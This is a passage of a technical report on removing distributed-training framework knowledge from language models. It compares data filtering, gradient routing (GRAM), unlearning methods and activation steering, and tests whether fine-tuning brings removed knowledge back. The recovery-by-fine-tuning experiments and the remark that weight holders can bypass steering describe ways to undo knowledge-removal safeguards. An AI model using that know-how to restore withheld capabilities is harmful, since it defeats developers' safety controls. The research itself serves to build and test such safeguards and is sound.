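The filtered models exceed 1 on general knowledge because they spent the saved training time on more general articles. As Shilov and colleagues emphasise, their method had the highest loss on biology at any given level of adjacent knowledge. But the finished model lost 38 per cent of its effective training on the adjacent subjects, compared with 7 per cent for the weak filter. Losing a similar share of effective training on NCCL and adjoint codes would be a large sacrifice for lowering the compute ratio on framework text from 0.05 to 0.01.

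Absorption may be part of the cause. Shilov and colleagues left 90 per cent of the non-biology articles unlabelled, so the reserved part could have absorbed some medicine and chemistry along with the biology. Developers who apply the method to framework knowledge could guard against this by labelling MPI, NCCL and adjoint-code documents as text to keep.

Selective Gradient Masking withstood fine-tuning about as well as filtering did. Shilov and colleagues fine-tuned each model on an equal mix of biology and other text until it matched an untreated model on biology. The model treated with RMU, the unlearning method from the previous section, needed 13 million tokens of biology. The weakly filtered model needed 85 million, and the strictly filtered and Selective Gradient Masking models each needed 92 million.

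The method did worse at producing a good unrestricted model. Before deletion, the compute ratio on biology was only 0.15, because a few neurons had to learn the subject almost alone. When Shilov and colleagues enlarged the reserved part and let biology text update some of the shared parameters, the ratio rose to 0.70 before deletion and 0.12 after it. Developers who also want a good unrestricted model therefore have to accept less complete removal.

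### GRAM

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, developed a method designed to produce several versions from one run. They call it GRAM, for gradient-routed auxiliary modules. It adds a small module of extra neurons to every layer for each specialist domain. The rest of the network, including all the attention heads, is the core. With four domains, the neurons in a layer turn an input x into

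output = core(x) + m₁ × module₁(x) + m₂ × module₂(x) + m₃ × module₃(x) + m₄ × module₄(x),

where each m is 1 if that module is on and 0 if it is off.

GRAM's training rules are looser than those of Selective Gradient Masking. On specialist text, the core and the matching module make the prediction together. The module always learns from this text, and in the main test the core also learned from it half the time, at random. On general text, the core always learns, and a randomly chosen module is also switched on a fifth of the time so that the core learns to work with modules on or off.

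The more often the core learns from specialist text, the better the model performs with its modules on, but the more specialist ability remains when they are removed. Roland and colleagues tested this on children's stories sorted by topic. When they went from never training the core on specialist text to always doing so, the compute ratio rose from 0.88 to 1.04 on topics whose module was on, but also from 0.69 to 0.89 on removed topics.

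The stories also show what a model writes when the module for a subject is off. One prompt describes a boy woken by a strange whirring sound. The model continued the story with a small glowing alien when the module for alien encounters was on, and with tiny robots working in the fields when it was off. A model without framework knowledge would probably behave similarly, writing fluent code based on whatever related knowledge it retained.

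### The main test and its Lisp results

Roland and colleagues ran their main test on models with 800 million parameters. The general data contained about 16 billion tokens, with 13.4 billion from educational web text, 2.4 billion from code and 160 million from scientific papers. Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and "specialized code" each supplied about 40 million tokens, or 0.25 per cent of the total.

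The specialised code was Lisp, a family of programming languages that is rare compared with Python or C. Roland and colleagues took it from The Stack, a large collection of open-source code, and left the other languages in the general data. They chose Lisp to stand in for a niche or proprietary codebase. Their experiment is the closest pretraining evidence available on removing framework knowledge, since in both cases developers want to remove one specialised body of code and keep general programming skill.

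They compared GRAM with filtering, LoRA and MaxEnt. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes a model trained only on the general data and trains a small removable adapter for each domain. MaxEnt is an unlearning method that pushes a fully trained model's predictions on the forget set towards equal probability for every token. For the relearning test, they fine-tuned each model on about half a million tokens from each removed domain and kept the best result. The table gives average compute ratios over five versions of the model, one with none of the domains and four with one domain each.

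| Method | General text | Domains kept | Domains removed | Removed domains after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| GRAM | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| LoRA | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| MaxEnt | 0.89 | 1.01 | 0.46 | 0.91 |

MaxEnt had the lowest score on the removed domains, but fine-tuning restored most of the knowledge, so MaxEnt had largely suppressed it rather than removing it. Fine-tuning restored much less with GRAM, though slightly more than with filtering or LoRA. GRAM produced all five versions from one training run, while filtering needed five runs.

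GRAM's lead over filtering on the kept domains is probably an artefact of how the models were trained. The untreated reference model mixed different kinds of text within each update, but the other models of this size did not. In a check at 200 million parameters, an untreated model trained without mixing scored only 0.76 on a kept domain, against the reference model's 1. Roland and colleagues compensated for this when training GRAM by sampling the specialist text three or four times as often. Mixing made almost no difference to GRAM's score on removed domains, so the removal results are more trustworthy.

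Scores on the removed domains vary widely around their average of 0.54, which alone would suggest weak removal. Roland and colleagues report separate figures for a model with only the virology module on and for one with all four on.

| Text | GRAM, virology only | GRAM, all four | LoRA, virology only | LoRA, all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.76 |
| Lisp | 0.07 | 0.84 | 0.10 | 0.84 |
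| Virology | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| Cybersecurity | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Nuclear physics | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.60 | 0.83 |

Without its module, GRAM predicted Lisp only as well as the untreated model did after 7 per cent of its training, a score of 0.07. This is about as complete as removal can be, since the LoRA model, whose core never trained on the Lisp data, scored 0.10, and the difference is within the margin of error. Knowing other programming languages evidently helped very little with predicting Lisp. With all the modules on, the same GRAM weights scored 0.84 on Lisp, a substantial recovery but still short of the untreated model.

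This is encouraging for removing framework interfaces, whose names are as arbitrary as those of Lisp functions. But Lisp is easier to label because it usually sits in its own files. Framework code is mostly ordinary Python, so its average compute ratio would be well above 0.07 even if the framework's own names were removed just as completely.

People mostly write up layout know-how in papers, so the results on cybersecurity and nuclear physics are a better guide to it. Those scores are high partly because papers are largely ordinary English. When Roland and colleagues examined sample sentences token by token, they found that deleting a module mainly raised the loss on specialist terms such as "fission" and "scission".

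The Lisp results don't show whether removing Lisp damaged the model's other programming skills or how quickly the model relearned Lisp. Roland and colleagues report one score for all general text, most of which is web pages, so such damage might not have visibly lowered it. They also average the relearning results over all the removed domains.

### Larger models

To see how the results change with model size, Roland and colleagues trained models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters and increased the data in proportion. In the versions compared here, they kept virology and removed the other three domains. The last column, calculated from their figures, shows the size of the fine-tuning sample relative to the domain text in the original training data.

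| Parameters | Removed, GRAM | Removed, filtering | After fine-tuning, GRAM | After fine-tuning, filtering | Sample as share of domain text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 0.70 | 0.67 | 1.09 | 1.05 | 22% |
| 200 million | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 5% |
| 800 million | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 1.3% |
| 5 billion | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.2% |

GRAM stayed close to filtering throughout, and its compute ratio on general text was between 0.90 and 0.96. The figures for 5 billion parameters come from single runs.

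Removal seems to work better in larger models, probably because small models mostly learn general features of language, which they can learn from any text. Larger models learn more that is specific to a domain, so there is more to remove. But the compute ratio compares each model with an untreated one of the same size. In absolute terms, the larger models still predicted the removed domains better than the smaller ones. A developer worried about what a model can help someone build should care about this absolute level.

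The growing resistance to fine-tuning is also less impressive than it looks, because the attack weakened relative to the original training. The fine-tuning sample stayed at half a million tokens while the original training data grew a hundredfold. Someone restoring framework knowledge could use far more text, including every public manual and repository.

### Missing labels

Roland and colleagues tested absorption by training models with 400 million parameters with half the labels withheld. The filtered and LoRA models were trained on unlabelled text as if it were general text. GRAM switched on all its modules for unlabelled text and updated every parameter. After all four domains were removed, GRAM's compute ratio on them was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for both other methods. GRAM scored slightly lower on general text, at 0.96 against 0.99.

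Fine-tuning raised GRAM's score on the removed domains to 0.76, which undid some of its advantage. GRAM also did well in this test only when its modules were an eighth of their usual relative size. Developers would need some idea of how good their labels were before choosing the module size.

A more serious problem is that the researchers hid the labels at random, so the half of the Lisp files that kept their labels were typical of the rest. A framework classifier would instead miss particular kinds of document, such as renamed forks of Megatron-LM and tables of settings in the appendices of biology papers. The reserved part might never learn to recognise these from the labelled examples, and then it wouldn't absorb them. Roland and colleagues list non-random labelling errors as a question for future work.

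### When routing is better than filtering

If the labels are good and developers need only a restricted model, filtering is a better choice than routing. It removes about as much knowledge, resists fine-tuning at least as well, and needs no change to the network. Routing didn't solve the problem of mixed documents in these two studies either, because they labelled whole articles or whole collections. For a script that combines MPI and DeepSpeed, the token filtering that Rathi and Radford tested is a more direct remedy.

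Routing is attractive when labels are uncertain, as they are for documents about the disputed design ideas. If these documents are left unlabelled, the framework module may learn from those that resemble other framework text, such as an explanation of ZeRO, and deleting the module would then delete that knowledge too. Developers who want to keep the design ideas should label these documents as general text.

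Developers using GRAM could also postpone deciding whether to remove the design ideas by putting them in a separate module. One training run would then yield four versions of the model, with interfaces and layout results on or off and design ideas on or off. Comparing these versions on distributed matrix multiplication and adjoint checkpointing would show how much parallel-programming skill depends on the design-ideas module. GRAM suits this experiment better than LoRA, whose general score fell to 0.76 with all its adapters on. But some knowledge of the design ideas would remain outside the module, because the core model would sometimes learn from the labelled text and could reconstruct some of the ideas from its knowledge of numerical methods.

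Needing both a restricted and an unrestricted model is a weaker reason to choose GRAM, because a filtered model with a LoRA adapter did about as well when the labels were accurate and there was only one specialist module. LoRA is also already a standard tool. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that building GRAM into a production system would take significant effort. Anthropic, which collaborated on the research, says in *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* that it has not used GRAM in any production model and isn't sure it ever will.

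Nobody has yet shown that these results carry over to a working coding assistant. Both studies measured loss, and neither tested whether a model could write a program that runs. Roland and colleagues also left open how to train a GRAM model to follow instructions. Instruction training could undo the separation, for example if the training examples contained DeepSpeed scripts and updated the core. Developers would have to filter the examples or continue the routing during this stage, then repeat the tests on the finished assistant.

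## Unlearning after training

Filtering and gradient routing require a new pretraining run. Unlearning starts from a finished model, and for a small model it takes hours on a single GPU. But the knowledge is already in the weights, and unlearning may only stop the model from showing it. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a survey of unlearning for language models, separates methods meant to remove knowledge from methods meant to suppress it, and cites growing evidence that many methods meant for removal only suppress.

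### What the methods optimise

Each method starts with a forget set, which pairs prompts with unwanted continuations. For example, a prompt could be a PyTorch script that breaks off after `ShardingStrategy.`, with `SHARD_GRAD_OP` as the unwanted continuation. P(y | x) is the probability the model assigns to continuation y after prompt x.

Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training. It lowers the probability of the unwanted continuations by minimising

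loss = average of log P(y | x) over the forget set.

This loss has no lower limit. Cutting a probability from 1 per cent to 0.01 per cent reduces the loss as much as cutting it from 100 per cent to 1 per cent, so training keeps changing the weights long after the model has stopped writing the name. The model also uses those weights to write other code. Ren and colleagues warn that gradient ascent is very sensitive to its settings and can badly damage the model's general ability.

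Gradient difference adds a retain set, on which the model trains in the normal direction:

loss = average of log P(y | x) over the forget set − λ × average of log P(y | x) over the retain set,

where λ sets how much the retain set counts. The KL-constrained form has the same forget term but penalises any change in the model's predictions on the retain set:

loss = average of log P(y | x) over the forget set + λ × average KL divergence from the original model over the retain set.

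KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they are the same. Suppose the original model, at some point in an MPI program, gives `MPI_Allreduce` a probability of 60 per cent and `MPI_Reduce` 30 per cent, and the retain example continues with `MPI_Allreduce`. Gradient difference would raise the first probability, while the KL penalty would hold both where they were. The forget term still has no lower limit in either method, so the result depends on how well the retain term balances it.

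Negative preference optimization (NPO) fixes the missing limit. Let r be the new probability of the unwanted continuation divided by its original probability. The loss is then

loss = (2/β) × average of log(1 + r^β) over the forget set.

The NPO loss approaches zero as r, the example's current probability divided by its original probability, approaches zero, so there is less and less to gain from further forgetting. The gradient on each example equals that of gradient ascent multiplied by 2r^β/(1 + r^β), so how much gentler NPO is depends on β. When the probability has fallen to a tenth of its original value, NPO's gradient is 18 per cent of gradient ascent's if β is 1, but 89 per cent if β is 0.1.

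Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Unlearning for Source Code*, proposed a method called PROD, which trains the model towards a definite set of new probabilities. At each position in the unwanted code, PROD sets the unwanted token's probability to zero and scales up the others:

target(w) = original P(w) / (1 − original P(unwanted token)), for every other token w.

It then drops the least likely tokens, keeping the smallest group that makes up 80 per cent of the total probability, and trains the model to match the result. The targets always come from the original model. When Jiang and colleagues let the targets change during training, the output tended to collapse into the most common token.

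Take the FSDP example, and treat each setting as one token.

| Continuation | Original | After removing the unwanted setting | Final target |
|---|---|---|---|
| `SHARD_GRAD_OP` (unwanted) | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| `FULL_SHARD` | 30% | 60% | 67% |
| `NO_SHARD` | 15% | 30% | 33% |
| Everything else | 5% | 10% | 0% |

The invented figures show a problem with using PROD on framework knowledge. The probability moves to other FSDP settings, which are also in the forget set. Setting the probabilities of all framework names to zero at once doesn't help, because no sensible continuation would remain. It would be better to cut the script off earlier, at a point where ordinary code could also follow.

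### Early results on code

Jiang and colleagues tested unlearning on CodeLlama, a 7-billion-parameter code model. They tried to make it forget a collection of insecure code, calls from older versions of 252 packages, and 100 source files that represented copyrighted code. Gradient ascent, NPO and two other methods made the model forget the 100 files well but reduced its general coding performance by more than 60 per cent. The treated models refused to write code, repeated line breaks, or produced programs with invalid syntax. The PROD method preserved much more of the coding ability at the same level of forgetting.

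The damage grew with the length of the code to be forgotten. It was worst for whole files and mildest for library calls, where PROD did only slightly better than NPO. Framework interfaces are mostly short names, so removing them should do less damage. The trend is also a reason to leave whole Megatron-LM files out of the forget set, since most of their lines are ordinary Python.

None of the methods in this comparison trained on a retain set, so the comparison could not show how well gradient difference works. Jiang and colleagues tested robustness by giving the models the beginning of a forgotten file and checking whether the models continued it, but did not test whether the unlearning survived fine-tuning.

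### MUDAPIBench and the deprecated calls

The closest evidence on unlearning framework interfaces comes from *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026). They tried to stop code models from using deprecated calls, functions that a library's developers have replaced and advise against using. Their benchmark, MUDAPIBench, starts from 145 such calls in eight Python libraries, including PyTorch, TensorFlow, SciPy and scikit-learn. One example is `torch.norm`, which `torch.linalg.norm` has replaced.

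Liu and colleagues collected 65,596 open-source functions that use one of the replacements and cut each off just before the call. They had three models complete every function five times: Qwen2.5-Coder and StarCoder2, with 3 billion parameters each, and DeepSeek-Coder, with 1.3 billion. They kept a function for a model only if that model wrote the deprecated call in at least one attempt. For Qwen2.5-Coder, this left 81 deprecated calls across 6,055 functions. They used half of the functions for unlearning and the other half to test whether the model also avoided the same calls in code it had not trained on.

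This check is worth copying, but it favours contexts where the call appeared by chance. If Liu and colleagues used the same five attempts as their baseline, even an untreated model would seem to improve when sampled again. Fresh baseline samples would avoid this problem.

Liu and colleagues built the retain set from the same attempts. For each forget example, they took the completion with the most frequent non-deprecated call, so each prompt had both an unwanted and an acceptable continuation. To measure side effects, they searched 100,000 other Python files for code similar to the forget examples and compared the model's completions before and after unlearning.

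They tested eight methods, training LoRA adapters for five passes through the data with each. Five of the methods are already described. The other three were SimNPO (NPO without the original model as a reference), random-label tuning (training on unrelated continuations) and DPO, which here trained the model to prefer "I don't know". The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-Coder. Its second-to-last column shows how similar each unlearned model's completions of related code were to the original model's.

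| Method | Deprecated calls | Deprecated calls, unseen contexts | Replacement calls | Similarity on related code | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 33.5% | 33.9% | 19.6% | 100% | 51.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 2.1% | 2.0% | 3.9% | 54.9% | 42.7% |
| Gradient difference | 5.4% | 5.1% | 35.3% | 96.3% | 51.2% |
| KL-constrained | 4.0% | 3.6% | 13.4% | 71.8% | 50.6% |
| Random labels | 0.03% | 0.07% | 0.07% | 15.8% | 0.6% |
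| DPO | 10.7% | 10.2% | 27.6% | 93.8% | 47.0% |
| NPO | 13.1% | 12.9% | 27.4% | 93.0% | 53.1% |
| SimNPO | 1.6% | 1.4% | 0.8% | 49.6% | 41.5% |
| PROD | 12.9% | 12.7% | 14.8% | 78.1% | 45.7% |

Gradient difference best balanced removing deprecated calls against preserving coding ability. It removed about five sixths of the calls, and the model solved one fewer of HumanEval's 164 problems. Random-label tuning removed almost every deprecated call, but the model could then solve only one HumanEval problem.

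The other two models gave similar results. Gradient difference reduced deprecated calls from 28.3 to 3.8 per cent in StarCoder2 and from 30.2 to 2.0 per cent in DeepSeek-Coder, and the HumanEval score again changed by a single problem. However, similarity on related code fell to 87 per cent for StarCoder2 and 83 per cent for DeepSeek-Coder. HumanEval evidently can't reveal such changes, though a changed completion isn't necessarily worse.

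PROD did worse here than gradient difference on every measure in the table, perhaps partly because gradient difference had a retain set and PROD did not. The retain set can't be the whole explanation, since the KL-constrained method also had it and changed far more of the related code. NPO's weak forgetting fits the arithmetic above, because Liu and colleagues set β to 1. Jiang and colleagues set it to 0.1 and got strong forgetting with heavy damage, although their models and most of their tasks were different.

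Liu and colleagues also tested AdaLoRA-L, an editing method that trains the model to write the replacement call. Qwen2.5-Coder then wrote the replacement in 88 per cent of its completions, but its HumanEval score fell to 4.3 per cent. This result suggests that training a model to write MPI code wherever it would have used DeepSpeed could do a lot of harm.

### Differences between libraries

Forgetting depended heavily on the library. The table shows the share of completions with deprecated calls in unseen contexts, before and after gradient difference.

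| Library | Qwen2.5-Coder | StarCoder2 | DeepSeek-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| TensorFlow | 34.4% → 2.4% | 25.9% → 1.8% | 28.0% → 0.5% |
| PyTorch | 34.1% → 5.5% | 30.1% → 4.1% | 31.7% → 2.4% |
| scikit-learn | 31.1% → 18.1% | 27.7% → 11.7% | 30.5% → 8.8% |
| SciPy | 35.7% → 21.2% | 32.9% → 14.0% | 30.0% → 16.2% |

Liu and colleagues offer no explanation, but the amount of training data may be the reason. Going by their percentages, SciPy and scikit-learn each supplied only about 75 of the 3,043 contexts used to train Qwen2.5-Coder. If the amount of data does matter, a forget set dominated by DeepSpeed and FSDP would leave much of the model's knowledge of a smaller framework such as AxoNN in place, so developers should balance the examples across frameworks.

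Gradient difference also worked less well on calls that became deprecated only after developers had collected a model's training data. StarCoder2 still used these calls in 16 per cent of completions, compared with 3.5 per cent for calls that were already deprecated. For DeepSeek-Coder the figures were 12.2 and 1.7 per cent. Liu and colleagues suggest that the older training text already contained evidence against calls that were being phased out, which made them easier to suppress. Only three calls in StarCoder2's test and seven in DeepSeek-Coder's were deprecated later, so the estimate is rough. But almost all framework interfaces that a developer would want to remove are valid and in current use, so the higher figures are probably the better guide.

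### Why framework knowledge is harder to unlearn

The MUDAPIBench task removes an API call but not the knowledge of what the call is for. A model that no longer writes `torch.norm` retains the concept of a norm, and can still recognize when a program needs one and compute it another way. Without being told to, Qwen2.5-Coder used the available replacement almost twice as often after unlearning with gradient difference. The same shift would count as failure in framework removal, because a model that switched from DeepSpeed to FSDP would be just as able to set up a training run.

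The unseen contexts contained only calls that the models had been trained to avoid. The results therefore show that forgetting carries over to new code, but they don't show whether models also forget names they hadn't been trained to avoid. Framework names are arbitrary, so there is little reason to expect a model that unlearns one configuration key to lose another. Developers would have to list nearly all the names and include separate examples for unlearning layout know-how.

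Liu and colleagues did not run a relearning test or check whether the completed functions worked when run. The fall from 33.5 to 5.4 per cent could therefore be suppression, as it largely was with MaxEnt, whose effect mostly disappeared under fine-tuning. Gradient difference also changed the models' internal states very little, which gives some grounds for suspicion. Liu and colleagues count this in its favour because small changes protect other abilities, but it is also what one would expect if the knowledge were still there.

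### Steering the output and leaving the weights alone

In *UNBIND*, Shan, Xin and colleagues (2026) adjust the model's calculations while it generates output, instead of changing its weights. They tested this on two 7-billion-parameter code models, Qwen2.5-Coder and CodeLlama, after fine-tuning each on 300 pieces of Python code to be suppressed later and 8,280 to be kept.

UNBIND works on one layer of the network. At each position the layer produces a hidden state h, a list of numbers that represents the text so far. From examples of both kinds of code, Shan and colleagues calculate a direction w that separates the two. The activation measures how far a state lies towards the unwanted code:

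a = w · h − average of w · h on code to be kept, or 0 if the result is negative.

If a reaches a threshold, UNBIND changes the state to

new h = h − κ × a × v,

where κ sets the strength. The direction v is different from w. Shan and colleagues choose it from gradients so that the change makes the unwanted code less likely. States below the threshold stay as they are.

UNBIND reduced the models' overlap with the unwanted code by 97 to 99 per cent. On HumanEval+, a stricter version of HumanEval, the models solved at most two fewer of the 164 problems. The overlap was suspiciously low. In one setting it was 0.004, while a model fine-tuned without the unwanted code scored 0.091 just by writing plausible Python, so the treated model was avoiding code that a model without that training would have written by chance.

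Shan and colleagues also measured the loss on code related to the unwanted examples. For Qwen2.5-Coder, it rose by at most 0.5 per cent. For CodeLlama on one of the two datasets, it rose by 2.3 per cent on related code in the same language and 2.5 per cent on related code in other languages. Under the loss-compute relation assumed earlier, a 2.5 per cent rise corresponds to a compute ratio of 0.61, so a similar rise on NCCL or adjoint code would be serious.

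UNBIND would make sense for framework knowledge only if users reach the model through a service. The weights still contain that knowledge, so anyone who has them can leave out the extra step. There is also no evidence that one direction could separate framework knowledge from the rest of parallel programming. The 300 targets were specific pieces of code that the models had recently learned, whereas FSDP appears in thousands of different documents in a model's pretraining data.

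In the same experiments, gradient difference on Qwen2.5-Coder with one dataset cut the overlap from 0.485 to 0.004 but also reduced the number of HumanEval+ problems solved from 78 to zero. With the other dataset, it cut the overlap from 0.153 to 0.061 and left the HumanEval+ score unchanged at 91. Gradient difference is therefore not a safe default, despite its success on MUDAPIBench. Ren and colleagues describe a possible remedy by Bu and colleagues, which scales the forget and retain gradients to equal length before combining them so that neither dominates.

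### Removing all coding ability

In *Reveal and Release*, Xie, Teng and colleagues (2025) tried to remove a much broader skill, coding, from Llama 3 8B, a general-purpose model, while keeping its mathematical ability. They built the forget set by having the model answer programming problems, using prompts optimised to draw out relevant and varied answers. This produced 1,009 solutions, compared with 374 in the original dataset.

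They then trained a LoRA adapter on those solutions and subtracted it from the model, which moves the weights in the opposite direction from learning to code. Next, they trained a second adapter on mathematics problems and added it to repair the damage, then subtracted another coding adapter. The score on MBPP, a set of short Python problems, fell from 69.3 to 0.3 per cent. The score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell by about an eighth, from 74.4 to 65.1 per cent, even though the retain set consisted of the same kind of problem.

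In the same experiment, by contrast, RMU, the unlearning method that earlier sections compared with filtering, kept the mathematics score at 74.6 per cent but left the coding score at 20.6 per cent. Removing a whole ability thus seems possible, but the more complete removal also damaged mathematics, a neighbouring skill. The risk to parallel-programming skill may be greater, because MPI code is much closer to DeepSpeed code than arithmetic is to Python.

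The self-generated forget set is the more useful idea for framework knowledge. Xie and colleagues also tested it on name recognition, trying to make a model stop identifying people in text. At the same level of forgetting, the model's average score on other kinds of name was 0.28 with self-generated examples and 0.23 with an existing dataset. They suggest that a model's own answers match what it has learned more closely, so training on them disturbs the model less.

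### Building forget and retain pairs

The following procedure for removing framework knowledge is a proposal based on these studies. Nobody seems to have tried unlearning with MPI or NCCL code as the related skill to preserve.

Developers would first test the model for distributed-training knowledge. They could take public training scripts, cut each off a few lines before a framework call, and have the model complete it several times. As in MUDAPIBench, they would add a script to the forget set only if the model writes a correct framework name. The forget set also needs questions, broken configurations and launch commands, because a model could learn to avoid a name in code but still give it when answering a question. For layout knowledge, developers could ask for the best settings for a given model and machine and keep the answers that match published measurements.

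Each unwanted continuation then needs a partner, which is an acceptable continuation of the same prompt. Suppose a script has loaded a PyTorch model and started four processes. In five attempts, the model wraps the network in FSDP three times, calls DeepSpeed once, and once writes a plain loop that averages the gradients with an all-reduce. Liu and colleagues' method of choosing the most frequent acceptable call works here only if a filter first rejects every framework, which leaves the plain loop as the partner. Without the filter, the DeepSpeed version could be retained as the partner of the FSDP version. If every attempt calls a framework, developers can sample more or cut the script off earlier.

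The set would be fairly large, with about 19,000 contexts for 500 framework names, if it used the same ratio as Liu and colleagues, who used about 38 contexts per call for Qwen2.5-Coder. Gradient difference took them about eight hours on one workstation GPU, averaged over their three models. If the time grows in proportion to the data, this set would take two to three days, which is still very little compared with pretraining.

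### Choosing neighbours from MPI and NCCL code

Retain examples that share a prompt with a forget example protect the model's behaviour in training scripts but do little for fluid dynamics, so the retain set also needs scientific code that resembles the forget examples. Liu and colleagues found similar code by searching a random sample of Python files, but such a sample would contain hardly any MPI code. The search should cover C, C++ and Fortran repositories for scientific computing, and developers should match examples by operation as well as by vocabulary.

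| Forget example | Neighbour in the retain set |
|---|---|
| FSDP option that controls when a unit's parameters arrive | MPI all-gather that assembles pieces of a grid |
| DeepSpeed launch command for two servers | MPI launch command for a fluid-dynamics program |
| Megatron-LM flag for tensor parallelism | Block matrix multiplication across GPUs with NCCL |
| FSDP job that hangs because of a wrapping error | NCCL program that hangs because one GPU skips a collective |
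| DeepSpeed configuration file | Configuration file for a weather model |
| FSDP wrapper around a network | Ordinary PyTorch training loop on one GPU |

Developers should keep some examples of neighbouring skills out of training to use as tests, ideally all the examples of one skill. If they train on MPI and NCCL examples but hold out all the adjoint code, they can see whether the retain set protects skills it doesn't cover. Disputed material should stay out of both the forget set and the retain set.

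### Training and knowing when to stop

Gradient difference is a reasonable first choice. If it proves unstable, NPO plus a retain term is a safer alternative. With either method, the forget loss should cover only the tokens that carry framework knowledge. For example, most PyTorch programs use the `torch` in `torch.distributed.fsdp`, so lowering the probability of the whole expression would also teach the model to avoid `torch`.

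Xie and colleagues give rules for how far to go in each round. A subtraction is acceptable if it removes at least 90 per cent of the unwanted behaviour remaining at the start of the round, or if the forget score falls by more than the retain score. The repair step must then bring the retained ability back to at least 95 per cent of its level at the start of the round. These rules are too loose for framework knowledge. Comparing the two scores would allow a 59-point loss in MPI if DeepSpeed recall fell by 60 points. Losses allowed by the 95 per cent rule can also accumulate, since five rounds that each lose 5 per cent leave only 77 per cent of the original ability.

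Developers should compare every checkpoint with the original model and decide beforehand how much damage is acceptable, for example a drop of 2 points on the adjacent skills. The target score on the forget set is that of a reference model trained on filtered data, not zero. If no such model exists, developers can test the model on a framework released after its training data ended to estimate roughly how well it guesses names it has never seen. Training stops when the forget score reaches that level. If the adjacent skills fall by more than the limit first, the attempt has failed at those settings, and more training will probably damage them further. In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, general coding ability kept falling as training continued.

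Xie and colleagues also compared rounds that removed 90 per cent of the unwanted behaviour with gentler rounds that removed 60 per cent. The gentler version needed more rounds but reached similar scores on both coding and mathematics. Gentler rounds take more computing time overall, but they give developers more checkpoints to choose from.

### Signs of failure

Averages can hide the way in which a model has failed, so somebody should read a sample of its answers at every checkpoint.

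| What the model does | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Writes invalid syntax, blank lines or nothing at all | The forget term has damaged prediction in general | Return to an earlier checkpoint and use a lower learning rate |
| Avoids collectives in MPI programs | The model has learned to avoid vocabulary that both fields share | Add MPI and NCCL neighbours |
| Fails at ordinary PyTorch on one GPU | The forget loss covers shared PyTorch names | Restrict it to framework names and add plain PyTorch |
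| Uses FSDP where it once used DeepSpeed | The forget set covers too few frameworks | Add the missing frameworks and check the retain partners |
| Avoids a name in code but gives it when asked | The forget set contains only one format | Add questions, configurations and logs |
| Refuses anything that mentions GPUs | The model has learned to avoid the subject | Add GPU programs from scientific computing |

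Gibberish or empty output is the easiest failure to notice. In one example from Liu and colleagues, random-label tuning left four of five completions empty, and the fifth made no sense in context. A program that counts deprecated calls would have scored all five as perfect, because none contained one.

When a model avoids collectives, the damage is harder to spot because its programs may still be correct. A damaged model asked to add up a value from 512 processes might have one process receive 511 separate messages. An all-reduce arranged as a tree can combine the values in nine steps and send the result back in nine more. The slow version would still pass ParEval as correct MPI code if it finished in time, and only its efficiency score would fall. Evaluators should count how often the original and treated models use each collective on the same tasks, and treat a sharp fall as damage even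 if the pass rate is steady.

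## Testing whether fine-tuning brings the knowledge back

A treated model can score low on a test whether it has lost its framework knowledge or only suppresses it. Fine-tuning can distinguish the two cases because it can undo suppression without supplying any of the missing facts.

In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) built a model in which they knew the knowledge was suppressed. They taught it invented birth years for invented people, training only the first half of its layers until it answered 98 per cent of the questions correctly. Then they froze those layers and unlearned some of the birth years by training only the second half. Accuracy fell to 35 per cent, although the layers that had learned the birth years had not changed. A little fine-tuning brought it back to 83 per cent.

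### Deeb and Roger's test

Their definition of removal starts from a question whose answer could easily have been different, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. If unlearning has removed the answer completely, the treated weights would look the same whichever year was correct, apart from random variation in training. In symbols,

I(treated weights; answer) = 0,

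where I, the mutual information, measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Framework interfaces fit this definition well because their names are arbitrary, but design ideas, which a model can partly rebuild, fit it badly.

Nobody can calculate this quantity for a large model, so Deeb and Roger test for a consequence of it. They split the facts into a training group T and a test group V, and apply unlearning to both. They then fine-tune the treated model on T and test it on V. If the facts in T give no clues to those in V, any accuracy on V above chance must come from knowledge still in the weights. The test works because suppression often blocks answers on a whole subject, and fine-tuning on some of the questions unblocks answers to the others.

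Their main experiments used Llama 3 8B and four sets of facts: dates of twentieth-century events, MMLU questions, WMDP questions without near-duplicates, and invented birth years. In each run they fine-tuned on 628 questions and tested on 157 others, then averaged two runs with different test groups. They used prose for unlearning and multiple-choice questions for fine-tuning and testing, so a method could not pass by blocking one format. They tried six learning rates, making six passes through the data with each, and reported the best result.

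The score is

recovery rate = accuracy on V of the treated model after fine-tuning on T / accuracy on V of the original model after the same fine-tuning.

The original model gets the same fine-tuning because practice with multiple-choice questions can change its accuracy too. Deeb and Roger tested gradient difference, RMU and training on incorrect answers, with settings that reduced accuracy on retained knowledge by at most 5 per cent. For facts learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was above 88 per cent with every method. Even when they made RMU so strong that accuracy on retained knowledge fell to 25 per cent, fine-tuning restored most of the event dates.

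The recovery rate doesn't correct for guessing. If the original model scores 70 per cent on questions with four options, a model that guesses every answer scores about 25 per cent and has a recovery rate of 36 per cent. A rate of 88 per cent would still mean that the treated model had regained 81 per cent of the original's lead over guessing.

For the invented birth years, however, recovery was below 35 per cent for gradient difference and for training on incorrect answers, though it stayed high for RMU. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes fairly superficial changes, which are easier to reverse than pretraining. Unlearning therefore looks more robust when researchers test it on facts they have just taught the model. Framework knowledge comes from pretraining, so the 88 per cent figure is more relevant.

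### Methods designed to resist retraining

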